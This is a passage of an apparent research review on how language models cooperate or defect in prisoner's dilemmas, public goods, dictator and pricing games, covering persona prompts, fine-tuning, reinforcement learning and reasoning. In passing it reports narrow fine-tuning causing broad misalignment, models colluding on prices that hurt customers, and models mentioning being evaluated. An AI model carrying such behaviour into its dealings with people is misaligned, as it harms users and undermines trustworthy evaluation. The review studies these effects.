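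In other models, the persona has a large effect in the wrong direction. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The prompt described a criminal interrogation and told each player to minimise its penalties, which were 0, 2, 6 and 10. The researchers multiplied these penalties by ten numbers between 0.01 and 1,000. This only changes the units, since the same action still dominates and the penalties keep the same proportions. The prompt also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish".

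The table shows how many percentage points more often each model cooperated when given the cooperative persona than when given the selfish one. A negative number means that the model cooperated more often when given the selfish persona.

| Model | Penalties of 1 or less | Larger penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
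| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

When the penalties were small, all five models cooperated more when the prompt told them to be selfish than when it told them to be cooperative. With larger penalties, Claude and Gemini cooperated more when told to be cooperative, as expected, and GPT-5.4 Nano hardly responded to the persona. Qwen and Grok cooperated more when told to be selfish at every penalty size. Over the whole experiment, Qwen cooperated 7% of the time when told to be cooperative and 80% when told to be selfish.

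Han and colleagues think the interrogation story is the most likely reason for Qwen's and Grok's results, though they don't claim to have shown it. A suspect can cooperate with their partner in crime or with the police, and the two models may have treated cooperation as helping the police. But this explains only part of Qwen's behaviour, because a selfish suspect should still choose the action that lowers their own penalty, and Qwen mostly didn't.

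The translations may also have contributed. Han and colleagues used five languages, and the Arabic and Chinese prompts listed penalties but told the players to maximise a reward. A selfish player who took this literally would want the larger numbers, so would choose the action that counts as cooperation. That could explain much of Grok's reversal, but not Qwen's. Even if the persona effect were −100 points in both Arabic and Chinese, Qwen's average effect in the other three languages would still have to be about −85 points for small penalties and −47 for larger ones.

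None of this explains why Claude and Gemini reverse when the penalties are small. Small penalties need decimals, but the number format may not be the cause. In Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, using three decimal places instead of two changed overall cooperation by only about one point. An earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did not reverse. The cooperative persona raised its cooperation by 58 points at small scales and 68 points at large ones. Its successor responded very differently to the same persona prompt, so an experimenter can't assume that such a prompt produces the character it describes.

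### Where the default comes from

Even if the default is cooperative in some models, persona experiments can't show that assistant training made it so, although that training produces the assistant persona. The experiments compare prompts within a single trained model, so everything that its training contributed is present in every condition. Holding the weights fixed rules out capability as the whole explanation, but it also prevents the experiments from isolating the effect of training.

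A tuned model that plays a selfish character at a user's request is still acting as an assistant. Lu and colleagues' judging scheme allows for this by using separate labels for answers in which the model fully becomes the character and answers in which it shows some of the character's attributes but still identifies as an AI. A model that defects as a "game theorist" could be showing what its default character does on request, rather than what it would do without assistant training.

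Some evidence suggests that the assistant character draws on pretraining. Lu and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma 2 27B and found that the main directions separating the characters were almost identical. In base models, the Assistant Axis mainly promotes helpful human types such as consultants and coaches. Post-training may therefore have selected and strengthened a kind of character that was already common in human writing, along with any cooperative habits such characters have.

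This evidence has limits too. Lu and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemma by having the base model read answers that the tuned model had written. The result shows that the base model can tell these characters apart, but it doesn't show that the model would behave like a consultant if it had to choose a move. Gemma 2 dates from 2024, so its pretraining text may already have included chatbot output.

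Han and colleagues name post-training as one possible cause of Qwen's and Grok's reversals, and propose isolating it by comparing the base and tuned versions of one open model. The same comparison would help test whether assistant training creates a cooperative default, if both versions played with no persona and then with several explicit ones. If it does, the tuned version should cooperate more than the base version when neither has a persona, and the gap should shrink when both play the same well-defined character. *COOPSHIFT* already makes the no-persona comparison for seven families of small models. In most of its games, the tuned versions cooperated less than the base versions, so assistant training is unlikely to be the general source of cooperation in models of that size.

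## Fine-tuning models to cooperate or to defect

Researchers can also test whether training changes cooperation by training models themselves. They train two copies of one finished model a little further, each on a different objective, such as maximizing its own points in a game or both players' combined points. The copies have the same size and pretraining, and the researchers know exactly what the extra training rewarded. If one copy then cooperates and the other defects, the difference must come from the objective. The released training stages of open models can't isolate a cause this precisely, because each stage mixes many kinds of data.

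Capability isn't perfectly fixed during fine-tuning, since practice at a game could teach a model to read payoffs better. Comparing two tuned copies is safer than comparing one tuned copy with the original, because both copies have practised the game.

### Two versions of GPT-4o

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) used demonstration training to make two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One imitates an agent that cares only about its own payoff, and the other imitates an agent that also considers what would happen if everyone acted as it does. Each learned from 400 examples, in which the researchers had calculated the agent's best choice and written out the reasoning.

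All the examples were one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemmas, in which the second player sees the first player's move before choosing. Players don't know which role they will have, so they state a plan with three parts: what to do as first mover, what to do as second mover if the partner cooperated, and what to do as second mover if the partner defected. The second part measures disposition better than most of the games in earlier sections, because a second mover who returns cooperation gives up points for certain and can't expect anything back.

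The moral agent chooses the plan x that maximises

**u(x) = (1 − κ) · π(x, ŷ) + κ · π(x, x).**

Here ŷ is the behaviour the agent expects from others, and π(x, ŷ) is its expected payoff, averaged over the two roles. The second term, π(x, x), is what it would earn if its partner followed the same plan. The weight κ is 0 for the self-interested agent, and Lu, Dhanda and colleagues set it to 0.5 for the moral one. Both agents expect others to cooperate 33% of the time as first mover, 28% after cooperation and 11% after defection, the rates from an earlier experiment with people.

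One of the examples has payoffs of T = 90, R = 81, P = 38 and S = 34. The self-interested agent defects as second mover, since 90 is more than 81 and 38 is more than 34. As first mover, it compares

- cooperating: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.16
- defecting: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.72

and cooperates, in the hope that the partner will return the favour. Its plan is to cooperate first but never to return cooperation.

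With the same payoffs, the moral agent does better by returning cooperation. That lowers its expected payoff against ordinary partners from 51.2 to 49.7. But if both players follow the self-interested plan, the first mover gets 34 and the second gets 90, an average of 62, whereas two players who return cooperation get 81 each. The scores are

- never returning cooperation: 0.5 × 51.2 + 0.5 × 62 = 56.6
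- returning cooperation: 0.5 × 49.7 + 0.5 × 81 = 65.3

The second plan, which still defects against a defector, scores highest of the eight possible plans. In this game, any κ above about 0.07 would make the agent return cooperation.

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues then tested the models on six sequential dilemmas. For comparison, they gave the original GPT-4o a persona prompt describing each kind of agent.

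| Player | Cooperates as first mover | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Original, told to be self-interested | 66% | 100% | 34% |
| Original, told to be moral | 99% | 99% | 0% |
| Tuned to be self-interested | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tuned to be moral | 98% | 89% | 6% |

The middle column shows the clearest effect. The original model returned cooperation almost every time, even when the prompt told it to be purely self-interested. The self-interested version, fine-tuned on a few hundred examples, never did.

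The experiment provides much less evidence about training a model to be more cooperative. The original GPT-4o already returned cooperation at close to the maximum rate, so the moral version had almost no room to improve, and its rate was slightly lower. The original's figures may also be inflated, because the prompt included two sample answers to show the required format, and the second mover returned cooperation in both.

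The self-interested version may not have learned to calculate, either. Under the formula, with the beliefs used in training, a first mover should defect in five of the six test games, but the model cooperated in all of them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues suspect that the choice of training examples caused this, since many were games in which a selfish first mover should cooperate. The model may have learned the most common answer. It also couldn't write out a calculation, because the test limited its replies to 20 characters.

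The moral version responded more to the payoffs. In one test game, T = 90, R = 45 and S = 10, so two players who both cheat as second mover average 50 points, more than the 45 they would get by cooperating. The formula therefore favours cheating, and the model returned cooperation 32% of the time, compared with 100% in the other five games. But the formula also narrowly favours cheating in one of those five, where the model never cheated.

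### How far the preferences carried over

Neither version was fine-tuned on any other game. In a trust game, the original GPT-4o returned money to an investor 95% of the time, the moral version 88% and the self-interested version 55%. The self-interested version returned money less often than the moral one, as expected, but a self-interested player should never return money in a one-shot game.

The self-interested version did worse than the original model in the ultimatum game. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should accept an offer of 15 points if rejecting it would leave the agent with 10. The self-interested version rejected this offer every time, compared with about half the time for the original model. The training had evidently taught the model something narrower than self-interest.

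Lu, Dhanda and colleagues also had copies of each model set prices as two competing sellers. In this game, cooperation is collusion, which hurts customers. The competitive price is 1.47, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 1.93. The table shows the average prices at the end of three runs.

| Sellers | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt encouraging undercutting |
|---|---|---|
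| Original GPT-4o | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Self-interested version | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| Moral version | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The researchers see the moral version's low prices as consistent with its training. But the formula counts only the sellers' own payoffs, and each seller's profit is highest when both charge 1.93. An agent that chooses as if its rival will do the same should, if anything, charge more than a self-interested one. The extra training changed the model's prices, but not by carrying this formula over to a new setting. Perhaps the model learned a looser idea of moral behaviour that includes customers, since its training prompts described a "Kantian moral concern" in words as well as in numbers.

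### Training with rewards

Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own moves instead of showing it the right ones. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, used it to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google chat model, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They compared a selfish reward, the model's own points, with two moral ones. The deontological reward penalises the model for defecting against a partner who has just cooperated, and the utilitarian reward is the sum of both players' points.

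The two moral rewards encourage different behaviour. With the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating raises the players' combined payoff from 5 to 6 if the partner cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the partner defects, so a utilitarian reward favours cooperation in any single round. The deontological penalty applies only to defecting against a cooperator and doesn't cover how the model treats a defector. Neither reward directly encourages the model to punish defection, which reciprocity requires.

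Tennant and colleagues also trained a model to play selfishly and then switched to a moral reward, and the model unlearned its selfish strategy. This is better evidence that training can make a model more cooperative than the GPT-4o study provides, because the model started out defecting and had room to improve.

Some of the moral strategies carried over to other two-player games, but not to all four that the researchers tried. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that these games are too similar to the training game to prove that the model generalises. That seems fair, since a habit of choosing one of two actions can look like a moral principle when the next game has the same structure. *MoralReason* makes a similar objection to an earlier version of the GPT-4o work. The 2026 version goes beyond such games, but the pricing results suggest that a change in behaviour can spread without the principle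 behind it.

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, changed only the reward, not the game or the learning method. In their game, two players divide a pile of coins. Each coin is worth 10 points to one player and 1 point to the other, and the players must talk to find out who values the coins more. They earn the most over many rounds by telling the truth and letting that player take all the coins.

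The researchers trained copies of the same chat model, Qwen 2.5 7B, rewarding some for their own points and others for both players' points. Playing against themselves, the first group earned 27.5 points per round and the second earned 49.9, almost the maximum. The first group were honest about how much they valued the coins but still tried to take them all. The copies started with equal ability, so the difference must come from the reward.

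Rewarding models for their own points had the same effect in all three games and in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In the prisoner's dilemma, Piche and colleagues called the actions A and B and didn't name the game, so the models can't have been reacting to the word "defect". All of them scored above the mutual-defection level at the start of training and close to it by the end. The models repeatedly played copies of themselves, so steady cooperation would have earned them more points.

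This happens because ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as part of the environment. Defecting pays more against any fixed partner who won't retaliate, so each copy learns to defect, and neither takes into account that the other is learning the same thing. Piche and colleagues tried to correct this with a method called Advantage Alignment. A move's advantage is how much better things turned out after it than they did on average in comparable games. If Aₜ is the model's advantage in round t and Bₜ is its partner's, the method reinforces the model's move in proportion to

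**Aₜ + βγ · Bₜ · (γAₜ₋₁ + γ²Aₜ₋₂ + …).**

The first term is ordinary training. The second depends on how well the model has done in recent rounds, with γ giving older rounds less weight. Training reinforces moves that help the partner if the model has done well, and discourages them if it has done badly. The number β sets the strength of this effect. When Piche and colleagues set it to 0, every run ended in greedy play.

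With the extra term, Qwen learned something close to tit-for-tat. In the prisoner's dilemma, it cooperated with itself and with a partner who always cooperated. Against a partner who always defected, it lost the first round and then stopped cooperating. In the coin game, it averaged 41.6 points with itself and 26.2 against models rewarded only for their own points. Models rewarded for both players' total earned only 17.5 against the same opponents, as they had learned to cooperate but not to protect themselves from exploitation.

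The method isn't reliable yet. Two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play, and when Piche and colleagues tried it on OLMo 3 7B without adjusting the settings, the model's output became malformed in all three runs. Averaged over all eight runs, the models earned 44.9 points in the coin game, while their partners, which were trained on both players' points, earned 37.1. The greedy runs could account for that gap, so it doesn't show that the successful models take advantage of cooperative partners.

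### Does selfishness spread?

Training on one game could also affect how a model treats people elsewhere. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs* (2025), Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans used reinforcement learning to maximise a model's payoff in the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a cooperative opponent, and the model learned to defect. This is unsurprising if the opponent cooperates whatever the model does, because defecting then earns the temptation payoff in every round without retaliation.

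On three tests outside the training game, the trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than it had been before training. The tests were the dictator game, a questionnaire about narcissism, and Social Value Orientation, which measures how people weigh their own payoff against someone else's. The study's abstract gives the direction of the change but not its size.

The dictator game is the strongest of the three tests because the model has to make a choice. But it is still a game about points, and a model that has learned to take as many as possible might do so there without any wider change. The questionnaire is less similar to the training task, but it measures only how the model describes itself. A model that has started playing a selfish character would give selfish answers whether or not it would treat a user differently.

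Narrow training has had wider effects before. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that fine-tuning on a task such as writing insecure code can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The effects can also be beneficial. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues found that GPT-4o's score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 0.22 to 0.84 after fine-tuning on the economic games, although none of the 400 examples involved jailbreaks. It is hard to predict from the training data alone which other behaviours will change.

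### From game training to helpfulness training

These experiments show that a developer can change a model's disposition without changing its size or pretraining, but not that training the model to be an assistant did so. In every experiment, the extra training consisted of the game itself or a closely related one, with a target or reward for each move, and ordinary assistant training contains few such games.

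All of these experiments also began with models that had been through assistant training. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's tendency to put others first may come from training it to be helpful and harmless, but they can't test this because both of their versions had that training.

Assistant training could still affect play indirectly, if the good behaviour it teaches carries over to social dilemmas. OpenAI reports that using reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to train for beneficial traits improved models on dozens of benchmarks of aligned behaviour, including in areas the training didn't cover. But in *COOPSHIFT*, assistant training mostly lowered cooperation.

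Researchers could test the link by applying the two-copy design to a base model from before ChatGPT. They would fine-tune one copy on helpful conversations and the other on conversations of the same length and format in which the assistant is competent but indifferent to the user, with no games in either set. If the first copy then cooperated more in dilemmas with neutral labels, helpfulness training would be the cause.

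## How training to reason affects cooperation

Some studies find that models trained to reason cooperate far less, and others find almost no difference. Hardly any find the increase in cooperation that we would expect if capability made models cooperative.

The studies disagree partly because they compare different things. Developers can train a model to reason, but users can also make a model reason by asking for step-by-step working or switching on a "thinking" mode. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1 differ in both their training and how much they reason, while switching thinking on or off in a single model changes only what it writes before it answers.

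### Adding reasoning to GPT-4o

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) begins with a one-round public goods game for four players. Each player keeps or contributes 100 points, and the experimenter doubles the pool and splits it equally, so a contribution returns 50 points to the player who made it. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When it had to write out five or six steps of reasoning first, its cooperation rate fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the rate was 33%. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered cooperation by 58%.

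Reasoning training can't explain this drop, because the weights were the same throughout. The prompt gave the model no goal, selfish or otherwise, and described everything else, including future interaction, as uncertain. But in one five-step trial that Li and Shirado describe, the model's last step was to account for uncertainty and maximise self-interest, a goal it had supplied itself.

The study takes its title from a 2012 experiment in which people who decided quickly contributed more than people who took their time. Later experiments on people have had mixed results, so the parallel with people is weaker than the title suggests.

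### Five pairs of models

Li and Shirado then compared five pairs of models, running 100 trials of each game. Three of the six games measure cooperation: the public goods game, a dictator game with 100 points to divide, and a prisoner's dilemma in which each player can keep 100 points or give them to the partner, who receives 200. The table shows each model's result without reasoning, then with it.

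| Pair | Dictator game, share given | Prisoner's dilemma, cooperation | Public goods, cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 41%, 32% | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| Qwen3 30B, thinking off and on | 50%, 10% | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

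Cooperation is lower with reasoning in every comparison, but the size of the drop varies widely. The Claude and Qwen pairs are the cleanest comparisons because each tests one model with thinking off and on. Given the same payoffs and prompt, thinking eliminated Qwen's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma but barely reduced Claude's, so reasoning doesn't lead every model to defect.

The cooperative choice was always Option A, and Li and Shirado acknowledge that they didn't randomise the order. If models tended to pick the first option when answering quickly, reasoning could reduce cooperation just by removing that habit. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek V3 mostly chose Option B in the prisoner's dilemma without reasoning, and cooperation also fell in all five pairs in the dictator game, which has no lettered options.

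The other three games measure willingness to punish. In the first, the model can spend 6 points to remove 30 from a partner who received points from it and gave nothing back. All five reasoning models did this less often than their non-reasoning counterparts. In the second, the model can spend 6 points to punish someone who took points from a third person. The punishment rate was 98% for GPT-4o and 59% for o1, but it was slightly higher for the reasoning model in the DeepSeek and Claude pairs. The third is the ultimatum game, in which rejecting a low offer leaves both players worse off. With reasoning, the lowest offer that models would accept fell in three pairs and rose in two. Reasoning therefore had a more consistent effect on giving than on enforcing norms.

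Li and Shirado put GPT-4o and o1 together in groups of four for ten rounds of the public goods game. All-GPT-4o groups cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while all-o1 groups cooperated about 20% of the time and earned 740. These totals appear to be gains over the starting points, since each contribution adds 100 points to the group's total and all four members contributing in all ten rounds would add 4,000.

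In groups of two GPT-4o and two o1 players, cooperation began at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o contributed less in response to o1 keeping its points, while o1 contributed a little more than it did in all-o1 groups. o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners, at least early on, but groups earned less with each additional o1 player.

### Free-riding when players can punish

A group can sometimes sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues gave seven copies of a model this option in a 15-round public goods game. Each round, players choose between an institution where members can reward and punish each other and one where they can't. They then contribute up to 20 tokens to their institution's pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the institution's members share it equally. Each token spent on rewarding a player gives that player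 one token, and each token spent on punishing a player takes three from them.

If everyone contributes fully and nobody spends anything on sanctions, each player ends the round with 52 tokens, compared with 40 if nobody contributes. The prompts gave the models no goal. The table shows how they played.

| Model | Average contribution | Contributions of 5 or fewer | Average payoff | Pattern over the game |
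|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 | Rising cooperation |
| GPT-4o Mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 | Rising cooperation |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 | Rising cooperation |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 | Rising cooperation |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 | Unstable |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 | Fixed |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 | Fixed |
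| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 | Unstable |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 | Falling to zero |

The four conventional models all contributed more than any of the reasoning models. Llama did about as well as people in an earlier experiment with a similar design, who contributed 18.3 tokens on average. o1-mini mostly chose the institution without punishment, then stopped contributing. Two of the o3-mini versions kept giving moderate amounts, often 10 tokens, regardless of what happened. Llama and o1-mini behaved largely the same way when the researchers varied the game's parameters and wording.

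The results for o3-mini complicate the study's conclusion that reasoning undermines cooperation. Users can set how much o3-mini reasons, and its average contribution rose with each increase in effort. However, the highest setting also produced more free-riding than the other two, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran that setting only once, so this evidence is only suggestive. All the reasoning models in the study came from OpenAI, and none has a conventional version that differs only in its reasoning.

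High-effort o3-mini earned the least despite contributing more than any other reasoning model. Its contributions alone would have left each player with about 47.5 tokens per round. Players actually earned 37, so sanctions meant to protect cooperation must have destroyed around 10 tokens per player, more than cooperation gained.

The researchers also had GPT-4o classify the reasons models gave for their decisions. Players in the group whose cooperation rose were 63 percentage points more likely to use cooperative arguments than players in the group whose cooperation fell, who appealed more often to the Nash equilibrium and the benefits of free-riding. But people also tend to give cooperative reasons for cooperative acts, and the stated reasons may not have produced the choices. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) describes a model that treated one kind of partner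 differently, although its written reasoning didn't clearly attribute this to the relevant fact about the partner. The paper also found that models sometimes mention being evaluated.

### Models that defect without reasoning

Reasoning does not seem to be what makes models defect, since switching it off did not restore cooperation in Gemini 3 Flash. *CoopEval* (Tewolde et al.) compared a version with medium reasoning to one that had to answer without any explanation, and both defected almost every time in the plain one-shot dilemmas. Qwen3 30B also defected in a version without a thinking mode, but this is weaker evidence that models defect without reasoning because the prompt asked it to reason step by step. GPT-4o was again the exception, though it still kept its point about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

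Reasoning made little difference to Gemini's competence either. On *CoopEval*'s scale, where full cooperation scores 1, Gemini's average payoff in repeated games was 0.63 with reasoning and 0.65 without. When players could hand their decision to a mediator with a published plan, it was 0.87 with reasoning and 0.85 without.

These results are hard to compare with Li and Shirado's because *CoopEval* told every model to maximise its own points. Qwen3 30B, for example, always cooperated in Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma when it wasn't thinking. *CoopEval* used a later release and told it to reason as well as to maximise its own points. Any of these differences could have caused the change.

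Affonso's tournament also includes models with thinking on and off, with no instruction to be selfish. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39% of the time in one mode and 40% in the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without thinking and 26.5% with it, while DeepSeek's R1 cooperated more than V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. But the models without thinking still wrote a visible rationale before each move, so Affonso was comparing longer reasoning with shorter reasoning and could have missed a large difference between some reasoning and none. Most of these games also had several rounds, which gives a player who reasons well some incentive to cooperate.

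Other comparisons of the same weights give mixed results. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues found that written reasoning lowered cooperation by up to 77 points in Qwen2.5 Coder and 65 points in Gemma 3 12B, depending on the game. But in their public goods game, Llama 3.3 70B reasoned before every move and still almost always cooperated whenever it could see earlier rounds. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning first did not consistently stop the larger models from always cooperating.

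### Telling similar games apart

Lower cooperation isn't necessarily a failure, since a model that cooperates in every game may not be distinguishing dilemmas from other games. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* tested this with an easier game, the harmony game, in which cooperating earns a player more whatever the partner does, so even a completely selfish player should always cooperate. Three older models without reasoning (Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o) cooperated only about 60% of the time. Their explanations often mentioned matching the partner's behaviour, which would make sense in a repeated prisoner's dilemma but is a mistake here. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, which can all reason, cooperated every time.

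A model that cooperated indiscriminately would also score 100%, but the newer models adjusted their play to their partners. In the study's 20-round prisoner's dilemma, they cooperated far less with extortionate partners than with generous ones.

Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma itself hardly fell between the generations. Averaged over all scripted partners, Claude's cooperation rate stayed at 57%, and OpenAI's rose from 43% to 54%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect of the partner's strategy rose from 0.32 to 0.86 in Gemini but fell slightly in the other two families. The study's claim that reasoning models tended to give more weight to the partner's strategy is therefore true only of Gemini.

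The last round helps separate a model's willingness to cooperate from its understanding of the game. The three newer models did equally well in the harmony game, so they presumably all understood that a partner couldn't retaliate after round 20. With generous partners, Claude cooperated every time in that round and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation, and otherwise its choice depended partly on the partner's facial expressions, which the researchers showed it in pictures. Understanding the game better evidently didn't determine whether a model cooperated.

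De Melo, Feng and colleagues, who ran the study, point out that the two generations differ in many ways besides reasoning, including size, training data and safety training. When the researchers reduced the newer models' thinking, those models still beat the older generation in the harmony game. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what the models learned in training rather than from how long they think about each move.

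### Why reasoning might lower cooperation

The simplest explanation is that reasoning helps a model find the dominant strategy. A model that answers immediately may choose the option that sounds generous, while one that works through the payoffs finds that defecting earns more. This fits both the drop in GPT-4o's cooperation and the better play in the harmony game.

Discovering the dominant strategy can't explain the dictator game results, however. Anyone can see that giving away points leaves fewer for oneself, yet thinking lowered Qwen's gifts from 50% to 10%. Nor does it explain why o3 withheld help that it could have given without losing anything. Giving a model the dominant strategy also isn't enough to make it defect, since three large models always cooperated in Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's games although the prompt stated the equilibrium. Reasoning also seems to make the model treat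 its own score as the goal.

Another possibility is that reasoning training weakens the assistant persona. A model might become less agreeable as training rewards correct answers instead of answers people like. In a related account, Li and Shirado suggest that training on human feedback taught models to give, and that reasoning techniques brought in a competitive approach from programs designed to win at poker. The link to poker is speculative, because reasoning training mostly uses maths and programming problems, which have no opponent.

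Claude 3.7 and Qwen3 30B had both been trained to reason, but with thinking switched off they cooperated in every prisoner's dilemma. This is evidence against the idea that training a model to reason weakens its persona in general.

The training stages in *COOPSHIFT* give mixed evidence on how training to reason affects cooperation. Reinforcement learning on maths nearly ended DeepSeekMath's contributions, but Nemotron's last three stages, which used similar tasks, hardly changed its cooperation in long games.

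Research on personas also doesn't settle whether training to reason weakens the assistant persona. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) examines how rewards for checkable answers affect a model's sensitivity to persona prompts, a question it says earlier work had largely neglected. It aims to preserve a model's ability to express different personas during this training. But a model that responds less to persona prompts might hold more firmly to its default character, so lower sensitivity wouldn't show that the assistant persona had weakened.

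The remaining explanation is that newer models recognise textbook games and reproduce the standard answer. This would account for Gemini 3 Flash defecting without any reasoning. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that this could happen because developers may now train even their non-reasoning models on text that reasoning models wrote. A model could then have learned that one should defect in a one-shot dilemma, and would not need to work it out each time.

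Recognising the game doesn't always lead a model to defect. In *Impact of Task Phrasing on Presumptions in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o inferred that it was playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma although the prompt didn't name the game, and it always cooperated in the first round. When the researchers flipped the payoffs so that the usual advice no longer applied, GPT-4o switched to the other action 70% of the time if it answered directly but only 35% of the time if it reasoned first. Reasoning made it rely more on the usual advice. The newer models' success in the harmony game suggests that they are better at checking the payoffs, but nobody has given them the same flipped game.

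### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most useful experiment would compare a model saved just before reasoning training with the same model afterwards. Both versions would play with and without reasoning, and the prompt would give them no goal. If reasoning reveals the dominant strategy, both versions should cooperate less when they reason, and they should play alike when they answer directly. If the training weakens the persona, the later version should cooperate less than the earlier one even when it answers directly. Researchers could also check whether the later version's activations had moved away from the assistant end of Lu and colleagues' Assistant Axis.

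The experiment should include dictator games, where there is no strategy to work out, and harmony games, where cooperating is also the selfish choice. A general loss of agreeableness would reduce giving in the dictator game without making the model any better at the harmony game. To test whether the model is recognising textbook dilemmas, researchers could put the same payoffs into unfamiliar stories and altered payoffs into familiar ones. A model that relies on the textbook would keep giving the textbook answer after the payoffs changed, and might lose its tendency to defect when the story was unfamiliar.

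Separating the calculation from the goal would also help. An experimenter could give a model that answers without reasoning first a short, accurate statement of what each action earns, and in another condition add that the aim is to maximise its own points. If only the added sentence reproduced the fall in cooperation, the reasoning model would be defecting mainly because it had adopted a selfish goal that nobody gave it, rather than because it had discovered the dominant strategy.

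## Whether agreeable models are exploited by partners who defect

A player who cooperates readily does well with partners who do the same, but a partner who defects can exploit that player. The defector's gain depends on how the player responds to defection, so a high cooperation rate doesn't by itself make a model exploitable.

### What a defector gains

Take the standard payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and a partner who defects in every round. If the player still cooperates at a rate q, it earns 0 in those rounds and 1 in the others, while the partner earns 5 and 1. Their average earnings per round are

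- player: 0 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 − q
- defector: 5 × q + 1 × (1 − q) = 1 + 4q

Each time a model cooperates with a constant defector instead of defecting, it loses 1 point and the defector gains 4. If the model cooperates at rate q, the defector averages 1 + 4q points per round, which is more than mutual defection gives whenever q is above zero. Mutual cooperation gives each player 3 points, so constant defection does better than that only when q > 0.5. For other payoffs, the threshold is q > (R − P) / (T − P), where R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, and T for defecting against a cooperator.

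The table includes two rates from experiments described below, 0.045 and 0.44.

| Cooperation with a constant defector | Player earns | Defector earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.045 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 0.44 | 0.56 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |

At 0.44, the player loses almost half of what it could have earned by defecting. The defector would still have earned slightly more by cooperating, provided the player cooperated in return.

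A partner can sometimes earn more by defecting occasionally than by defecting in every round. If a player overlooks occasional defections and keeps cooperating, a partner who defects in a share d of the rounds earns 3 + 2d per round, and the player earns 3 − 3d. When the partner defects a fifth of the time, the partner earns 3.4 and the player earns 2.4. A model that punishes only frequent defection has this weakness, but a test with a constant defector would miss it.

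In 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, which tit-for-tat won. Strategies that do well against many different partners tend to be nice (they don't defect first), retaliatory (they defect soon after an unprovoked defection) and forgiving (they cooperate again when the partner does). A model can be nice without being retaliatory, and the lack of retaliation is what lets a partner keep exploiting it.

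### How earlier models handled defection

*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) measured niceness, retaliation and forgiveness in Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. Each model played 100-round games against partners who cooperated at random with a fixed probability. The models were usually nice, but none showed all three traits against the same partner.

Llama 2 mostly defected when its partner cooperated less than 40% of the time. When the partner defected in fewer than about 30% of rounds, Llama 2's play resembled unconditional cooperation, which an occasional defector can exploit. GPT-3.5 still cooperated in 20% to 40% of rounds with partners who mostly defected. Llama 3 was much harder to exploit, since it cooperated less than 30% of the time unless its partner always cooperated.

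Llama 2 could also stop retaliating. Against a partner that always defected, it switched to defection within about 10 rounds and kept defecting if it could see only the last 10 rounds. When Fontana and colleagues showed it the whole game, it went back to cooperating, and did so in nearly every round after the 50th. With the standard payoffs, each round of cooperation would have earned it nothing and its partner 5 points. The researchers suggest that Llama 2 preferred positive words and had trouble using long prompts. The other two models behaved the same with short and long records, and several later models cooperated less when given a longer record.

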